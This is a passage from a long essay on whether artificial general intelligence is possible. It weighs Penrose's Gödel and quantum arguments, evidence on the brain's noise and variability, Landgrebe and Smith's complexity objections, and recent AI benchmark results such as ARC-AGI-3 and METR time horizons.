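Penrose thinks it is implausible that people couldn't recognise the soundness of their own methods. If those methods formed a system of axioms and rules, people could see that each axiom was true, and they would hardly rely on rules they considered dubious. Chalmers answers that a program that simulates a brain needn't take this form. A neural network takes in a statement and eventually produces a yes or a no, without any obvious axioms. A mathematical method can convert its verdicts into a system of axioms and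 rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the network, and nobody could tell by inspection that they were valid.

Someone might discover which program a brain runs by scanning it. The scan would use information from outside the program, and Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a system from learning about itself in this way.

Penrose also doubts that an unknowable algorithm could have evolved. It would have to answer questions that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and our remote ancestors gained nothing from such an ability. He thinks that natural selection instead favoured a general capacity for understanding, which we can apply to mathematics. That is plausible, but a general capacity could still be computational. Aaronson adds that arguments that something couldn't have evolved have a poor record in biology. He also notes, jokingly, that only a few odd people are obsessed with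 proving theorems, as we would expect if it had no survival value.

Penrose also argues that if engineers trained robots to do mathematics, they would know the training procedure, even if the resulting program was unimaginably complicated. They could use this knowledge to construct a formal system that captured everything the robots could reliably establish, and the robots, he argues, could then recognize a truth that the system couldn't prove. But the engineers could know how to produce the robots without knowing that everything the robots assert is true. Penrose responds that the engineers could remove the robots' errors. A critic can reply that no procedure guarantees they have found them all.

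### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that doesn't require anyone to inspect a system and see that it is sound. Chalmers thought that most critics had missed it and that it was much more interesting than the first. In outline, a mathematician reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that the formal system $F$ captures my reasoning, or in short, "I am $F$".
2. My reasoning is sound, so $F$ must be sound. Let $F'$ be $F$ with the extra assumption "I am $F$". If the assumption is true, $F'$ is sound too.
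3. So the Gödel sentence of $F'$ is true, and $F'$ can't prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that it is true by assuming that I am $F$, which is exactly the kind of reasoning $F'$ should capture. This is a contradiction, so I am not $F$.

Chalmers found no obvious flaw in how this argument handles $F$. He concluded that the problem was the innocent-looking claim in step 2 that I know my reasoning is sound. Consider the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". If I believed it, my belief would be false. If I am certain that I never believe anything false, I can conclude that I don't believe it. But that is what the sentence states, so I now believe it and have contradicted myself. This happens whether or not I am a computer, so Chalmers blamed the contradiction on the certainty about one's own soundness, not on the idea that human reasoning is computational.

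Penrose replied that a reasoner can trust itself without contradiction if it does so only about statements that a particular program never stops. He imagined a reasoner that asserts all the true statements of this kind and no false ones. It can know that it is always right about them, because the troublesome sentence about its own beliefs isn't one of them.

The restriction works for Penrose's imaginary reasoner because that reasoner isn't a program. If it were, "I never assert this sentence" would mean "a search through this program's outputs never finds this sentence", which is a statement that a program never stops, so the contradiction would return. Penrose is therefore right that a non-computational mind could consistently be certain of its own soundness about these statements, while a computational one couldn't.

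Penrose's case that human minds are non-computational requires people to be certain that their own reasoning is sound. It isn't clear that people have this certainty, and neither of his arguments establishes that they do. Mathematicians trust their methods because the methods have worked well and other people have checked them. A program could have the same confidence for the same reasons, without proving that it is sound.

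### Could engineers use the same physics?

For Penrose to be right, the brain would have to use physics beyond standard quantum mechanics, because a digital computer could simulate a standard quantum computer, given enough time. Penrose (1990) argues that non-algorithmic action is likely to occur only where present physical theory has an important gap. He thinks the gap is in the account of how quantum states give way to the definite objects of everyday life, which is why collapse is so important in Orch OR.

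Penrose more or less accepts Chalmers's reply that engineers could exploit the same processes. In *The ascendancy of man*, an interview for *Times Higher Education* (Patel, 1995), Penrose said that if people knew how to harness the relevant physics, they could in principle build a genuinely intelligent non-human device, which might not even be biological. But he added that "it certainly is not going to be via computing".

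Both men therefore accept that physics allows AGI, but the reply doesn't show that digital computers could achieve it. If some human abilities depended on a non-computable process, AI companies would be building the wrong kind of machine, at least for those abilities.

The reply also gives no timetable. In 1996, Penrose acknowledged that nobody had yet discovered the theory he was looking for. Engineers would have to identify the process, learn how neurons isolate and control it, and build something that does the same. Evolution had no theory, so engineers might manage without a complete one, perhaps by experimenting with microtubules or living neurons. But the steady progress in simulation that Chalmers cites is little help in predicting how soon anyone could build a non-computable device.

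How much this would delay AGI depends on how much human performance relies on the process. If people used it only to recognise a few exotic mathematical truths, a digital computer could lack it and still match them at nearly all cognitive tasks. Penrose expects computers to lack far more, because he thinks every kind of understanding requires consciousness, which a computation can't produce. He predicts that sufficiently sensitive questioning would eventually expose a computer that lacked understanding. Unlike the arguments from Gödel's theorem, people can test this prediction by questioning computers.

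## Does the brain's messiness make its fine physical details unnecessary?

Many people reject the quantum objection without working out any coherence times. They point out that the brain is a messy organ that keeps working anyway, and they reason roughly like this:

1. Brains go on thinking despite random variation in their signals, the death of cells, changes in temperature and large differences between individuals.
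2. A process that depended on a delicate quantum state, or on any other finely tuned physical detail, would break down under those conditions.
3. So thinking doesn't depend on such details, and a model of the brain can leave them out.

If this is right, it answers Penrose and also makes E2, the claim that people will be able to emulate a brain, easier to believe, because engineers would have much less to measure and simulate. Biologists have plenty of evidence that brains are messy, but it is less clear how much follows from that.

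### How messy are brains?

When researchers repeatedly give a neuron exactly the same input, its firing times often vary by about a millisecond. One cause is heat, which makes ion channels open and close at random. Synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, are also unreliable. A small synapse often releases no neurotransmitter when a spike (the electrical pulse of a firing neuron) arrives. When it does release some, the size of the response varies, with a standard deviation typically more than a fifth of the mean.

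Noise seems to limit how thin axons, the brain's wiring, can be. In an axon less than 0.3 micrometres wide, a single sodium channel that opens by chance can set off a spike without any input. These false spikes become exponentially more common as axons get thinner, and simulations suggest that axons below about 0.1 micrometres would be useless for communication. The thinnest known axons in any species are about that wide.

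Brains cope partly by averaging. If $N$ neurons carry the same signal and each adds its own independent noise, the signals add up in proportion to $N$ but the noise only in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, so

$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} \propto \frac{N}{\sqrt{N}} = \sqrt{N}$$

A hundred neurons together therefore give a signal ten times as clear as a single neuron does. This works only if each neuron's noise is independent of the others', since averaging can't remove an error that all the neurons share.

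Some of what looks like noise in the brain may not be noise. *Neural variability, or lack thereof* prefers the term "unexplained variability", because researchers generally don't know what a neuron's function is. If a neuron in the visual cortex also takes part in mental imagery, its activity will look very erratic to someone who assumes it only responds to what the eyes see. Measurements of variability therefore probably overstate the noise.

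Changes in temperature are a hard test for neural circuits, because warming speeds up different ion channels by different amounts. Eve Marder's laboratory at Brandeis University warmed the neurons that control part of a crab's stomach from 7°C to 23°C. Their rhythm became about four times as fast, but they kept firing in the same order and at the same points in the cycle. Human brains normally stay within a few degrees of 37°C, but surgeons sometimes cool patients to about 18°C for heart operations, until the brain's electrical activity stops. The patients usually keep their memories. People also lose roughly a tenth of the neurons in their cortex between the ages of 20 and 90, and many can still reason well at 90.

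### Different brains, similar behaviour

The crustacean stomach also provides the best-known evidence that very different circuits can do the same job. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated the lobster's version with three model neurons and seven synapses. They used five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, ranging from no effect to almost complete control of the receiving cell. Trying every combination gave them

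$$5^6 \times 6^4 = 20{,}250{,}000$$

circuits. About 20% fired in the right order. The researchers then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. On all 15, 452,516 circuits (2.2% of the total) fell within the normal range. In one pair with very similar rhythms, the strengths that the researchers compared all differed by at least a factor of three. Only one synapse had to stay within a narrow range. It was weak in 99.9% of the successful circuits, as it is in real lobsters.

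Because this was a simulation, it shows only that lobsters could differ this much. *Models Wagging the Dog* (Nowotny and Rabinovich) questions whether real circuits vary so widely and whether a database of simulations is a good way to find out. But measurements of the same identifiable neuron in different animals show severalfold differences in its ion currents. *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions* (Grashow, Brookings and Marder, 2010) also reports experimental evidence that synapses can make up for differences in how excitable neurons are.

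Nearly 98% of the combinations in the lobster simulation failed, which is less encouraging for anyone who wants to build such a circuit. If engineers chose the settings of ten circuits at random, all ten would work about once in $3 \times 10^{16}$ attempts. Real neurons do better because they adjust their ion channels and synapses in response to their own activity, so one change can offset another. Brains may therefore tolerate large differences between individuals only because these adjustments keep each brain in balance, and a model might have to include the adjustments too.

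More drastic evidence comes from operations in which surgeons remove or disconnect one half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults*, scanned six adults who had lost a hemisphere between the ages of three months and 11 years. On tests with a population average of 100, they scored 91 to 118 for verbal comprehension and 72 to 95 for perceptual organisation, which includes spatial reasoning. In the remaining hemisphere, regions that normally work together as a network were as closely coordinated as in people with whole brains, but the links between networks were unusually strong.

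The researchers chose these six people because they were doing well, and many patients do much worse. In *Determinants of Functional Outcome after Pediatric Hemispherotomy*, Ramantani, Cserpan and colleagues (2024) followed 455 children for an average of five years after surgeons disconnected a hemisphere. Of these, 77% could walk unaided and 68% could speak, but only 8% could deliberately grasp something with the affected hand. At least 199 had severe intellectual impairments, though their illnesses may have caused much of this.

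### Does this rule out delicate quantum states?

All this makes it very unlikely that thinking depends on the exact strength of every synapse or the survival of every cell. It also counts against a role for quantum effects only if these disturbances would destroy the quantum states in question.

The loss of a hemisphere doesn't seem to be a serious problem for Orch OR, because the quantum state the theory seems to need spans only about 200 neurons, and a patient's remaining hemisphere has billions, with all their microtubules. It would be a serious problem for a theory that thought needs a single quantum state across the whole brain. The random opening of ion channels also barely disturbs Fisher's nuclear spins, because phosphorus nuclei barely respond to electric fields. A system can be noisy in one respect and precise in another, as error-corrected quantum computers are.

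Tolerating one kind of disturbance also doesn't show that a brain could tolerate others. Brains can cope better with gradually losing billions of cells than with a slight chemical change at certain receptors. For example, about 100 micrograms of LSD, spread throughout an adult's body, can transform perception for hours. Landgrebe and Smith cite psychoactive drugs and brain diseases as evidence that a partial disturbance can impair thinking as a whole.

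Microscopic events do not always average out. In *Co-operativity in neurons and the role of noise in brain*, Mitra, Roy and Hastings (2007) speculate that quantum mechanics might affect how a single ion channel works, but expect the effects to disappear across many channels. That is reasonable for a thick axon, but in a very thin one a single channel can trigger a spike. Rod cells in the eye can respond to a single photon. But these cases involve randomness rather than long-lived quantum coherence, so they do not prevent simulation.

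The argument from messiness is most persuasive against theories like Orch OR, which require an enormous number of particles to stay coordinated while their surroundings keep disturbing them. Even against these theories, it mostly repeats, less precisely, what decoherence calculations already suggest.

### What birds and photosynthesis suggest

Evolution can also produce a delicate process and protect it for as long as it needs to last. European robins sense the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when they migrate, and the leading explanation is quantum. In this account, light strikes cryptochrome, a protein in the bird's eye, and makes an electron jump from one part of the protein to another, leaving two unpaired electrons. Their spins start out correlated and then switch back and forth between joint states. The Earth's field slightly changes how they switch, so the direction the bird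 is facing affects how much of each chemical product forms.

The field changes an electron's energy by an amount nearly five million times smaller than the typical thermal energy in the bird's body. It can still have an effect because the spins interact only weakly with their surroundings and the reaction finishes in about a millionth of a second, before the spins lose their coherence. Experiments have found that radio waves far too weak to heat a robin can disorient it. In 2021 researchers reported that the robin's version of the protein responds to magnetic fields in a test tube, but nobody has shown that it does so in a living bird.

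Robins are as warm and noisy as other animals, so if this explanation is correct, some delicate quantum processes can survive in messy organisms. But the example gives little support to Orch OR. A 25-millisecond event would last about 25,000 times longer than the reaction in the robin's eye. The robin's brain also receives only the chemical result, so a model could replace the process with a curve that relates this result to the direction of the field.

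Research on photosynthesis shows that people can also be too quick to find a use for quantum effects. In 2007 researchers in Berkeley cooled a light-gathering protein from bacteria to −196°C, fired laser pulses at it, and saw oscillations that lasted more than 600 femtoseconds. They suggested that energy was moving through the protein as a coherent wave, which might help it take an efficient route. Other groups then reported similar oscillations at higher temperatures, including in the algae that Mavromatos describes.

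Many researchers have since concluded that most of these oscillations came from vibrations in the molecules. A 2017 experiment estimated that the coherence supposed to help move the energy lasts only about 60 femtoseconds at room temperature. Photosynthesis still depends on quantum physics, but it doesn't seem to need long-lived coherence between electrons. It is therefore a weaker precedent for Orch OR than it appeared when Hameroff and Penrose cited it in 2014.

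### How much detail does a working model need?

A model may have to include a physical detail even if that detail can vary a great deal. A car can drive with its tyres at many different pressures, but not without tyres. To find out what a brain model can omit, researchers have to build models that omit things and see what those models still get right.

In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried this with a single neuron. They took a detailed simulation of a neuron from a rat's cortex, including its branches, ion channels and synapses, recorded its responses to many random inputs, and trained artificial neural networks to predict those responses. A network needed five to eight layers to match the simulated neuron with millisecond precision. When they removed one kind of receptor, the NMDA receptor, from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

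This shows that a neuron can do much more than one unit of an artificial network, which just adds up its inputs and applies a simple rule. It also shows that another system can reproduce the simulated neuron's behaviour without representing any of its ion channels. But the researchers imitated a simulation rather than a living cell. If real neurons rely on something the simulation left out, quantum or otherwise, the artificial network would be missing it too.

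In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model that covers a whole brain but treats each neuron very simply. It uses a map of an adult fruit fly's brain with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The voltage $V_i$ of neuron $i$ changes according to

$$\tau \frac{dV_i}{dt} = V_{\text{rest}} - V_i + g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the input from other neurons. Without input, the voltage returns to its resting value $V_{\text{rest}}$ at a speed that depends on $\tau$. When another neuron fires, $g_i$ jumps by an amount proportional to the number of synapses between them and then fades. The jump is positive if the other neuron is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. When $V_i$ reaches a threshold, neuron $i$ fires and its voltage resets. All the neurons have the same constants, and the model ignores their shapes.

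When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to sugar in real flies, and identified neurons that flies need to start feeding. It also made good predictions about how flies clean their antennae. These results are impressive for such a crude model, and they suggest that for some simple behaviours, the wiring matters much more than the details of individual neurons. But the model doesn't learn, and its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, so it provides little evidence about how much detail is needed to simulate thinking.

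Knowing how neurons are connected isn't always enough to simulate what they do. Biologists published a wiring map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but nobody has yet built a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. The map doesn't show how strong the synapses are, or how chemicals that spread between cells change the circuit's behaviour.

Researchers are still collecting the basic data on mammal brains. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The project had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. A human brain has more than a million times the volume of that sample. In November 2025 a team that included the Allen Institute in Seattle announced a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with nearly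 ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The team combined data from many animals instead of copying one mouse's wiring, and nobody has shown that the simulation can do what a mouse does.

By October 2026, nobody had reported an emulation of a whole mammalian brain that reproduced the animal's behaviour, so E2 still depends on a guess about how much detail is needed. The evidence that the brain is messy makes it more likely that an emulation could work with most of its parameters slightly wrong, but it doesn't show which processes engineers can leave out.

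### Is the brain too messy to model?

Landgrebe and Smith base their case against AGI on the brain's messiness. They call the brain a complex system, meaning one that keeps changing, never settles into equilibrium, and behaves differently in different contexts. They think nobody can model such a system adequately, mainly because its behaviour is non-ergodic.

In mathematical terms, an ergodic process $X$ satisfies

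$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X]$$

The left side is the average over time in one history, and the right side is the average over all possible histories. To show how the two can differ, Landgrebe and Smith use a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In every round, you toss a fair coin that multiplies your wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. Averaged over all possible outcomes, wealth grows by 5% a round:

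$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.6 = 1.05$$

But someone who plays for a long time will win about as often as they lose. One win and one loss together multiply their wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, so the typical change per round is

$$\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$$

which is a loss of about 5%. If everyone starts with \$100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about \$13,000, but the typical player has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players end up ahead, and a few enormous winners pull up the average.

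Landgrebe and Smith apply the same idea to machine learning. Training on past examples guarantees good performance on future ones only if both come from the same distribution, and in a non-ergodic world they won't.

However, the gamble is easy to model. A few lines of arithmetic are enough to predict both the average wealth and what happens to a typical player, so a non-ergodic process can still be modelled. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack its regularity. But then the gamble can't show that human behaviour is too irregular for a machine to learn. People's lives contain many regularities. For example, words usually mean the same thing from one day to the next, and dropped cups fall to the floor.

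Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. If they are right, an organ of about 1.4 kilograms does this without a complete model of the world. They would need a further argument to show that no machine could do the same.

### Three objections to simulating the brain's physics

Landgrebe and Smith have three objections to the argument from the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle:

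- the principle is unproven, and physics provides good models mainly of artificial or highly idealised situations;
- nobody can obtain the data about a brain that the simulation would start from;
- even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, and wouldn't predict what happens in an open environment.

The lack of a proof only removes one argument for AGI. It isn't evidence that AGI is impossible.

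Their objection about missing data is more serious, and the brain's messiness is the best answer to it. Heat constantly rearranges the particles in a person's brain, yet the person remains intelligent, so intelligence can't depend on one exact arrangement. If the lobster circuit is a good guide, it doesn't depend on one exact set of synapse strengths either. So engineers don't have to measure a particular brain perfectly, because any of the many arrangements that work would do. The failure rate in the lobster simulation suggests that finding one could still be very difficult.

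The objection about open environments sets too high a standard for AGI. Neither a woman nor an exact simulation of her could predict next year's share prices. But if she can find her way around an unfamiliar city, a simulation with all her abilities could too, provided it received the same sights and sounds.

Landgrebe and Smith also reply to an argument from the mathematics of neural networks. A large enough network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. They rightly point out that this theorem doesn't show that training would find the right network, that real situations don't stay within a fixed range, and that intelligent behaviour may not be a stable function. Beniaguev and colleagues did train a network to approximate a simulated neuron well, but that neuron never changed, so their result doesn't answer the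 worry about new situations.

### Does an AGI have to copy a brain?

Landgrebe and Smith first made their case in a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied that their argument confuses two meanings of "cannot". Perhaps nobody currently has the mathematics to model complex systems, but this doesn't mean that none could exist.

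Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport answers that the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion, whereas nobody has shown that they rule out AGI. Mathematicians can prove that some tasks are impossible, such as writing a program that can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith claim the same kind of impossibility for AGI but offer no such proof. They argue that AGI would require an advance greater than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists have ruled out such an advance. Rapaport points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

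Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 paper partly supports his diagnosis. They say the necessary models can't be obtained in practice, and accept that simulating a brain could still be possible in principle. Yet they conclude that no machine will ever be an AGI. A practical obstacle could last for centuries, but showing that it will last forever requires a further argument. Rapaport's reply is limited too, because the possibility that someone will invent new methods is no reason to expect them soon.

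He also argues that a model can be useful without being perfect. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but Rapaport thinks the important question is whether they would have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. He borrows another example from the physicist Frank Wilczek. Someone flying a hot-air balloon doesn't need a description of every atom in it, because nearly all of that information would be a distraction.

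Rapaport's broader objection is that AGI doesn't require a copy of the brain. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said in 1977, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." He compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough. He also distinguishes emulating a person, which means going through the same internal steps, from simulating the person's abilities by any method that gives the same results. AGI requires only the same results, and since people's abilities vary, its abilities only have to fall within the human range.

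Others have suggested that engineers could borrow basic computations from biology instead of the brain's design. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (Page, 2026) proposes six that any adaptive system has to perform, including deciding which inputs matter and judging whether something is good or bad for the system. Page presents this as a working hypothesis, so it isn't yet evidence that a machine with those six abilities would be intelligent.

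If AGI doesn't have to copy a brain, Landgrebe and Smith can't show that it is impossible just by showing that nobody can model a brain accurately. The argument from messiness also matters less, because engineers who use a different design don't need to know which of the brain's details are dispensable. But any AGI would still have to cope with the same changing world that people do. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will keep failing on material absent from their training, and researchers can test that prediction on existing systems.

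## What do present AI systems show about the two objections?

Anyone can now check that prediction, because today's AI systems are a good test of both objections. They run on conventional digital chips, which don't use functional quantum effects, and they didn't go through the selection pressures our ancestors faced. If such a system matches people at a task, then the task requires neither those effects nor those pressures. This holds however neurons turn out to work. For example, a pocket calculator shows that long division doesn't require entangled nuclei, even if brains use them for it.

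Failures are weaker evidence. A system might fail because it lacks some quantum process or the right evolutionary history, or because it has a poor design or too little training. AI systems have often failed at something one year and managed it the next.

Successes are also harder to interpret than the calculator suggests, because the systems learned most of what they know from people.

### Learning from what people wrote

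A language model learns mainly by predicting text. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, written $\theta$, to reduce

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next and $N$ is the number of tokens. A confident correct guess adds almost nothing to $L$, and a confident wrong one adds a lot.

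A language model predicts text better if it can do arithmetic, knows facts and has some grasp of what people want, so training it to predict favours these abilities, although nobody programs them in. Suppose a pharmacist in a story hands over 30 tablets, tells the patient to take two a day, and says they will last for… A model that can divide 30 by two will predict the next word better than one that can't.

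Developers then train the model further. People rate its answers, and it attempts math and programming problems that a computer can check. When an attempt succeeds, training makes similar attempts more likely. This stage can teach the model methods that nobody showed it, but it builds on abilities the model learned from human text.

A defender of the history objection can therefore say that these systems reuse what evolution produced. A defender of the quantum objection can similarly say that if people reach insights through quantum processes, their books record those insights, and a machine can repeat them without being able to reach any of its own.

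The second reply fails once a system solves problems whose answers nobody has written down. The first reply is harder to dismiss, because language models depend on human text. But people also depend on what others have worked out. Hardly anyone would invent algebra alone, and children learn it from adults who learned it from books. Engineers also already have the text, so needing it doesn't stop them from building AGI. A text-trained AGI still couldn't show that engineers could have produced intelligence on a planet where it had never evolved.

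Some systems rely much less on human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules, and beat the strongest programs then available. But board games have fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike most situations in life.

### How much could evolution have stored?

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, estimated how much of the brain's wiring our genes could specify. The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so its capacity is at most

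$$3 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 6 \times 10^9\ \text{bits} \approx 750\ \text{megabytes}$$

The brain has roughly $10^{11}$ neurons and $10^{14}$ synapses. Picking out one neuron among $10^{11}$ takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits, so a list of where every synapse leads would need

$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

Specifying every connection in a human brain would take about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold, even if the whole genome described the brain. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The genome can contain only compact rules, such as which types of cell connect to which, so most of the detail has to come from learning, chance and the way cells interact as they grow.

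Zador used the bottleneck to argue that evolution matters a great deal. Many animals can do impressive things too soon after birth to have learned them from experience, so the inherited rules must be very good. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), which Zador co-wrote, later tested the idea on artificial networks by using a much smaller network to generate the connections of a larger one. The method compressed some networks by several orders of magnitude, and the large network sometimes performed almost as well before any training as a fully trained one.

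A similar calculation gives a rough size for the genetic changes in our lineage since it split from the chimpanzees'. The two genomes differ at about 35 million single letters. About half of those changes happened in our lineage, which is about one letter in every 170. Recording the position and new letter takes about 10.5 bits per change, so the full list would take about 23 megabytes. This leaves out inserted, deleted and duplicated stretches of DNA, but most of the changes it includes probably have no effect on the brain.

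Meta trained its Llama 3 models (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of text, which is as much data as 80,000 human genomes can hold. Most of what a language model takes from people must therefore be what they learned during their lives and wrote down, because evolution could not have stored that much in their genes.

The genomic bottleneck doesn't refute the history objection, because it limits how much engineers would have to discover or replace, not how long the search would take. Even a small amount of information can be hard to find. A six-digit passcode contains only about 20 bits, but a thief who has to guess it faces a million possibilities.

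### The strongest results so far

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games designed to test how well a system copes with unfamiliar tasks. A player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The games assume only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and can block each other. The non-profit that runs the test first gave it to about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game.

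*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports how Astra, OpenAI's most advanced released model, performed on games that ARC Prize keeps private. ARC Prize ran Astra with two kinds of harness, the software that passes a game to a model and returns its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

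| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. OpenAI had already reported this for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%.

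Either score could be the fairer comparison with people, depending on what one wants to know. The Standard harness tests different companies' models on equal terms, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should succeed with it. But human players remember their reasoning between moves, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to how people took the test.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure, because it reflects how much experience a player needs before understanding a game. Astra's notes show part of how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game's objects and controls, then used it to write plans several steps ahead.

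Astra's performance on these games counts against the view that quick learning in an unfamiliar setting requires quantum effects in neurons. It also weakens the history objection, since Astra somehow acquired the basic knowledge of objects that people may get partly from evolution. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and nothing in them happens by chance. ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI.

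AI systems can also complete much longer tasks than they could a few years ago. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

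A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks that take an expert two working days. Most of METR's tasks also involve software and have clearer instructions and scoring than most jobs, so the horizon doesn't mean that the model can replace someone for two days. Still, tasks of that length require planning and recovering from mistakes, and a digital computer evidently can do both.

### Where the systems fall short

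Open-ended research has no scoring program. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers by human researchers. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. The outcome was similar when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol. Two papers are a very small sample, and both models are older than Astra. But the failure fits a pattern in which AI systems are better at carrying out research than at judging which results are worth having.

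Language models also learn far less efficiently than children. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of about 13. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many. Researchers have tried to narrow the gap through the BabyLM Challenge, in which teams train models on at most 100 million words. In the first round, in 2023, the winning models scored higher on the challenge's language tests than some models trained on trillions of words. This suggests that models can learn the basics of a language from much less text than companies use, but these small models can't hold a sensible conversation about law or fix a large program.

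Part of the gap may come from everything else a child takes in. The computer scientist Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has received about $10^{15}$ bytes through the eyes, some 50 times the data in the text used to train the largest language models. But children who are born blind learn to talk and reason well without this data, so the quantity of visual data can't explain the whole gap. Inherited learning rules are an obvious candidate for the rest, and this is where the history objection looks strongest. Astra's efficient play doesn't remove the difficulty, because Astra learned each game quickly only after training on far more text than anyone could read.

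The systems also use far more energy than a human brain. Running Astra on the games cost about \$26,000 with the Standard harness. ARC Prize calculates that a human brain uses energy equivalent to 0.6 cents of electricity during a 90-minute session, long enough to attempt about nine games. An expensive AGI would still be an AGI, but engineers are far from matching the efficiency of the brain that evolution produced.

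Physical skill is the other obvious weakness. Goldfeder and colleagues mention a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Such tasks are hard for robots. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge of late 2025, teams competed to control a simulated robot through 50 household tasks, and the winning entry scored 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks.

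AGI concerns cognitive tasks, so a machine might qualify without being able to grip a cup. But cooking in a stranger's kitchen also involves working out where things are likely to be and what to do when they aren't there, which is cognitive by any reasonable definition.

One explanation for this weakness is that vision and movement have a much longer evolutionary history than algebra, so engineers have more to reproduce. Another is that the internet contains an enormous amount of text but few detailed recordings of what hands feel and do. Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody could ever make suitable training data for practical intelligence, because people use it unconsciously.

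Driving is evidence against that strong claim. People find it hard to describe how they judge that a pedestrian is about to step into the road, yet driverless cars do something that serves the same purpose. Kusano and colleagues (2025), at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, studied 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without a human at the wheel. They found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than they would expect from human drivers in the same areas. Waymo was assessing its own product and chooses where its cars operate, but the cars still do much better on real streets than one would expect if such skills were impossible to train.

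### Do the benchmarks mislead?

Landgrebe and Smith think that high test scores are poor evidence of general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench on which the leading models scored about 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found that 59.4% had serious flaws, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which is a strong sign of contamination, meaning that the answers had been in their training data.

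On SWE-bench Pro, which uses some code that isn't public, the best models scored only about 23% when it was released. The new problems were also longer and harder, so contamination doesn't explain the whole difference, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge.

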